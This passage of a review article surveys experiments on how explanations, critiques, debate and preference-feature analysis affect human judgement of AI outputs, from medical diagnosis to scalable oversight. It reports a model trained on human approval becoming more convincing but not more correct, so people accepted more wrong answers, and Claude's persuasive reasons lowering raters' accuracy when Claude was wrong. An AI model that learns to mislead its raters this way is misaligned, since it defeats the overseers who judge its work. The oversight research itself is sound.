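| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list (3.2 to 16.3). Length doesn't explain the advantage over the lists, because the lists were slightly longer on average.

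In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw step-by-step reasons or a plain answer. This gives little support to the paper's suggestion that the reasons helped radiologists notice mistakes. The radiologists also didn't seem to check the reasons closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they matched it 94% of the time if the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91% if it didn't.

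Better advice may account for much of the gain, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. One more correct answer from GPT-4 across the 20 cases could raise radiologists' scores by up to 5 points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations, but disappeared when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check excludes cases where GPT-4's help made a larger difference.

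*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also reports a benefit for specialists. The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases, was 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Concepts that users can correct

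A concept bottleneck model lets a reader correct a mistaken concept and see whether the answer changes. With an ordinary explanation, a reader who finds a mistake can only ignore it or reject the answer. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction with experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

Twelve dermatology clinicians each judged whether ten skin growths were melanoma or a harmless condition. The model predicted concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70% of the growths correctly. Clinicians could change any concept with a slider. Seven did, making 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from how the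 clinicians would have.

The clinicians were right on 78.6% of the growths where they made changes and 78.0% of those where they didn't. All 12 saw the concepts, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped. Where the clinicians made no changes, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust in a model that was only 70% accurate, but clinicians who were right 78% of the time would often have agreed with it even without relying on it.

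The 104 lay people played the card game Blackjack instead of making diagnoses. The model identified concepts such as the total of the player's cards, then recommended a move. Some people used a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, and others used one that did so 81.3% of the time. Seeing the concepts raised the share of best moves people made from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. The combined result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each group had about 13 people.

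Being able to correct concepts added no significant benefit. Only 23 of the 52 people who could make corrections did so. They agreed with the model more often on the hands where they made changes, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Because these 23 chose to make corrections, they may have differed from the others in skill or interest.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's output. In half of the design, people made their own judgement first, then revised it after seeing the output. In the other half, they judged with the output in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared.

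The order had almost no effect on final accuracy, which differed by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, neither of them significant. Seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. However, the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so the rise represents roughly four people.

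These numbers are too weak to establish that the order mattered almost as much as who was judging, which is the claim made in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Both could be right if early suggestions make people more likely to follow the AI, since this helps when the AI is right and harms when it is wrong.

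### Why the results differ

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more often when it was wrong, had no clear effect on primary care physicians, and seemed to help radiologists. Several differences between the experiments could explain these mixed results, but the researchers varied only some of them.

| Possible cause | Skin photographs | Radiology | Correctable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
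| Expertise | Students and physicians did the same task | Specialists only | Experts and lay people did different tasks |
| Format | Varied at random | Varied at random, but GPT-4's accuracy changed too | Varied among lay people |
| AI accuracy | Fixed | Differed between formats | Two models for lay people |
| Timing | Varied at random | Not varied | Not varied |

Expertise is the most natural explanation. In Zewe's article, the lead researcher says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. But many of the lay people also gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and some still abandoned a correct one. If expertise protected the physicians, it was probably because they knew enough to test the AI's explanation. In the radiology study, step-by-step reasons benefited more and less experienced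 radiologists similarly, but all of them were specialists.

The AI's error rate affects whether following its advice helps, as the results for moles show, and may also affect who benefits. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and Daneshjou (2024) tested physicians with two AI systems. According to Xu and colleagues, one was right 84% of the time and narrowed the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin, while the other was right 47% of the time and widened it. This comparison doesn't show whether explanations become more or less useful as an AI makes more errors.

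Another conjecture is that explanations help when they contain a step the reader can check. This fits several results. A Blackjack player can add up the cards, and a radiologist can compare a list of findings with the scan, but a lay person can't easily tell whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. It fits less well with the finding that radiologists were willing to accept correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasons. None of the experiments tested this factor separately. To test it, researchers would have to keep the diagnosis, length and tone the same and change only whether the reader could verify the reasons.

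## Choosing between two answers: explanations, critiques and debate

Developers who train models on human feedback usually ask raters which of two answers is better, but in most experiments with explanations, people judge answers one at a time. In the earliest experiments where people had to choose, they compared whole programs instead of answers.

### Choosing between classifiers

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that marks the words or parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's decision. They showed people explanations from two classifiers that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied partly on words unrelated to religion, such as those in message headers. Most people picked the other one, which did better on new text despite scoring lower on the standard test.

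In a 2022 study called HIVE, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave people a harder task. Participants saw explanations of an image classifier's individual predictions and had to judge which predictions were correct. The explanations made people more likely to believe the predictions but did little to help them find the wrong ones. An explanation can therefore reveal a general fault in a classifier without showing which of its answers are wrong.

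In a later test, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, asked 60 people to choose the best of three image classifiers, which were right on 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of standard test pictures. All three gave the same answer for every picture participants saw, so only the explanations differed. Each explanation marked the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier's decision, using one of four methods. Participants made their choices, spent about 15 minutes either rereading the explanations or discussing them with one of two chatbots, and then chose again. One chatbot was a standard model, and the other, EMCEE, had extra training in discussing explanations. The table gives the share of correct choices. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

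| Explanation method | Before, all groups | After rereading | After standard chatbot | After EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

Each figure in the last three columns comes from only five people, but the differences between methods are large. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so the experiment can't show how often explanations reveal the better model. It does show that people can miss signs of the better model when the explanations contain them, and that being able to ask questions may help people find them.

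### From judging one answer to choosing between two

Results for single answers can give a rough prediction for pairs. In the model behind d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, readers' impressions of wrong answers follow a bell curve centred on 0. Their impressions of right answers follow one centred on d′, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A reader who has to choose picks the answer that makes the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, centred on d′ with a standard deviation of √2, so:

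expected share of correct choices = Φ(d′ / √2)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table applies the formula to the study of exam problems.

| What participants saw | d′ for single answers | Expected share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | 61% |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | 62% |
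| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | 65% |
| Full reasoning trace | 0.57 | 66% |

The last column is an inference, since nobody in that study chose between two answers. Its figures are also uncertain because the study's estimates are. If the answer-only figure is 55%, the figure for traces could be from about 52% to 77%.

The formula assumes that exactly one answer is right and that the reader's impressions of the two answers are independent. Readers may do better than it predicts. For example, if a hard question makes both answers look equally doubtful, the doubt cancels out in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two impressions, the standard deviation of the difference falls from √2 to 1, and a d′ of 0.57 gives 72% instead of 66%. Readers may also do worse, because two long explanations take twice as long to read as one and people may skim them.

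Some experiments allow a prediction without assuming bell curves. Steyvers and colleagues used a confidence score that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, so their participants' scores of about 0.6 suggest that people would choose correctly about 60% of the time. But the paired answers are to different questions, not to the same question as they would be for a rater.

Comparing outputs directly can reveal differences that rating them separately misses. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators favoured the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time when they compared outputs directly, and 54.2% of the time when they scored them against a list of criteria. However, by one estimate, output length could account for about two-thirds of the direct comparisons' advantage over guessing.

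### How well people choose

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how well people choose between two answers without any explanation. They had a small OpenAI model write two long factual answers to each question, then added factual errors to one. Human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the better answer in 76.8% of the rest. If they had guessed on the ties, they would have been right about 72% of the time overall. GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with a tool that checked individual facts by web search.

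*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help improves people's choices. In one of its eight tasks, people saw two chatbot replies and picked the one the original user had preferred. One group had no help. A second saw the candidate answers with a short reason for each, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but were not told which one Claude favoured. A third worked through smaller questions written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, many with answers already filled in.

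On 412 pairs, the majority vote of three raters was right 46.1% of the time without help, 50.2% with the reasons and 44.7% with the smaller questions. Guessing would score 50%, so there is no sign that either kind of help worked, or that people could do the task at all. The task may have been unfair, because the raters didn't see the user's earlier conversation. For example, one user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and the reply the user preferred ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. In its reasons, Claude called this question out of place without prior context. All three raters who read those reasons chose the other reply, while all three without help chose the one the user preferred.

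Giving people reasons for each candidate answer didn't stop them from choosing the one Claude favoured. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 16% of the time. They didn't know which answer Claude favoured, so its reasons for that answer were probably more persuasive than its reasons for the others.

The same thing happened across all eight tasks, which included spotting lies and unsafe plans. Claude's reasons lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Claude got wrong, and raised it by 7.3 points on questions Claude got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The groups came from separate studies and may not have been randomly assigned, so differences between the participants could explain part of these changes.

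When people without help disagreed with Claude about two nearly identical replies, they were right 42 times and Claude was right 25 times. A rater who adopts Claude's view loses this advantage. When they disagreed about other pairs, Claude was right 75 times and people were right 28 times.

### Critiques

Training a model on people's choices between answers can make its later answers harder to judge. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people check a model's programs and its answers to reading questions, before and after training that rewarded human approval. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted more of its wrong answers. Raters may therefore need help finding mistakes that a model has learned to make convincing.

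An AI can help people judge an answer by writing a critique, in which it looks for faults. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2022 with summaries and in 2024 with computer code, using a model called CriticGPT. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critiques helped people find flaws in both, but the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

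A critique can be as hard to judge as the answer, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, added critiques of the critiques. They expected each level to be easier to judge than the one below. Their 32 annotators took multiple-choice tests in maths and English that were too hard for most of them. The annotators answered some questions alone and others after reading two AI answers, with or without rounds of AI critique. The table gives their accuracy for three of the combinations of test and model.

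| Test and AI model | Alone | With two AI answers | Plus two critiques | Plus two critiques of those critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers, which were right more often than the annotators were. People who compared two answers did 5 to 7 points better than the AI's own average, so they weren't just copying. The critiques added another 2 to 8 points. The percentages fit 64 questions per test, so the critiques would have added one, two and five correct answers. The next round lowered accuracy in all three rows, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

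Wen and colleagues also had people judge one another's work, and compared critiques with asking more people. On an easier maths test, accuracy rose from 66.3% for a single answer to 90.6% for a critique of critiques. But a majority vote among five people answering separately, which takes about the same effort, would have reached 81.8%, so more than half of the improvement could have come from collecting more opinions.

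### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false argument will be easier for an opponent to expose than for the judge to notice. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped people answer questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too, so some of the advantage came from the debaters finding relevant passages.

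Two later studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the rest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. Before and after questioning GPT-4o advisers, which could cite sources, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. It selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant judged a single case, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied all the arguments.

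| Topic and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points in the COVID-19 study, while the single adviser lowered it by 1.3 (1.4 using the rounded figures in the table). The single adviser was persuasive, but its good and bad effects nearly cancelled out. With the study's subgroups combined, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth. It fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser argued for the falsehood, which means people accepted 63% of its wrong positions.

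Those rates give a d′ of about 0.67, so the formula for pairs predicts that people who saw both sides would choose correctly 68% of the time. The debate group scored 70.1%. The close match may be partly luck, because people's prior knowledge affects their impressions of both sides, and the debaters also answered each other. But it suggests that debate may help mainly because people hear both cases and so don't simply favour the only side they have heard, even if they are no better at judging each argument.

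The effect of debate also depended on who was judging. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 56.0% after hearing from the single adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the science study, accuracy rose 16 points after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028), but the final 57.6% was not far above guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final accuracy a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, with an interval from roughly −6 to 24.

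Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a participant might have to judge a statement about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). They nevertheless say that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was nearly the same as on the debated questions. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is too wide to show whether the benefit carried over fully or not at all.

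Combining separate judgements may help more than discussing them. When the researchers grouped people's answers after the fact and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Participants who discussed a debate in small groups did no better after the discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%).

Elasky and colleagues investigated which part of a debate helps the judge, using AI judges instead of people. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the second model's critique made the judge 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong solution. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

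In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the solution less often when a critic was present. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but if people react the same way, a critique will help only when it contains information the reader lacks and the reader still checks its claims.

### Describing how two answers differ

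Critiques and debates are arguments about which answer is right. Another approach is to describe how the answers differ and which differences influence people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of answers from seven collections of human choices. A separate OpenAI model turned each answer into a list of numbers that summarised its text. The researchers subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and the autoencoder rewrote the difference as a sum of about four features from a dictionary of 32.

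Language models then named the features and checked the names on other pairs. To see which features went with people's choices, the researchers used a version of the logistic formula behind reward models:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the choices. If β is 0.4 and the other terms are zero, an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature wins about 60% of comparisons, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The formula includes length because people often prefer longer answers.

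On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Raters also preferred confidence. In a collection from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or avoiding a direct answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points.

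The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672. Guessing scores 0.5, and a full reward model scored 0.766. In one collection, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the method to AI judges. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose between the answers in more than 27,000 pairs. All three favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. Claude was less likely than people to favour answers that fulfilled sensitive requests. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 tended to reject answers that pointed to outside resources, although Reddit users rated those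 answers highly. In the legal and academic collections, GPT-5.1 chose the answer that Reddit users preferred in only about 30% of pairs.

Wedgwood and colleagues also found a trade-off between readable features and accurate predictions. The most readable method produced 32 features, 18 of them with reliable names, and predicted the AI judges' choices with scores of 0.61–0.66. Methods trained to predict the choices scored 0.81–0.84 but produced at most six features with reliable names. The readable features therefore miss much of what drives an AI judge's choices.

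Developers can use these methods to learn what their raters reward. When Movva and colleagues corrected LMArena choices that had favoured harmful answers over refusals, a model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher on a safety test. But neither study tested whether seeing the features helps a rater choose. Both also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so they can't show which features mislead people into choosing a wrong answer. The features describe the text of the answers, not the activations of the model that wrote them.

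### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose the better of two answers after seeing explanations drawn from a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoder features or NLA descriptions. A small or recent one would be easy to miss, though. The CHIVE study found that such tools didn't help AI readers predict a model's behaviour, but it didn't test people or choices between answers.

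Some studies have tested related tasks. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent half an hour using a table of features from a program that sorts news articles. The table listed an error rate for each feature, and participants looked for features that were associated with the program's mistakes. This could help someone learn when to distrust a classifier, but it is a different task from choosing between two answers to one question.

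Denamganaï tested a choice between two texts, but both described an activation, and the judge was the NLA's own reconstructor, which did little better than guessing. Denamganaï also argues that reading activations can help a judge only with questions that the visible text doesn't settle.

By that argument, a description could help a rater in the earlier case of the rigged calculator, where Claude worked out 491 but the tool returned 492. Knowing that Claude had reached 491 by itself could help the rater choose between the two answers. The description would add little if both answers came with complete, correct arithmetic that the rater could follow.

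In a direct test, people would be randomly assigned to four groups and asked to choose between two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The first group would see only the answers. The second would also see the model's written reasoning, the third descriptions of its activations, and the fourth, as a control, activation descriptions taken from unrelated questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55% to 66%, researchers would need about 300 independent choices per group, or about 1,500 for an improvement from 55% to 60%.
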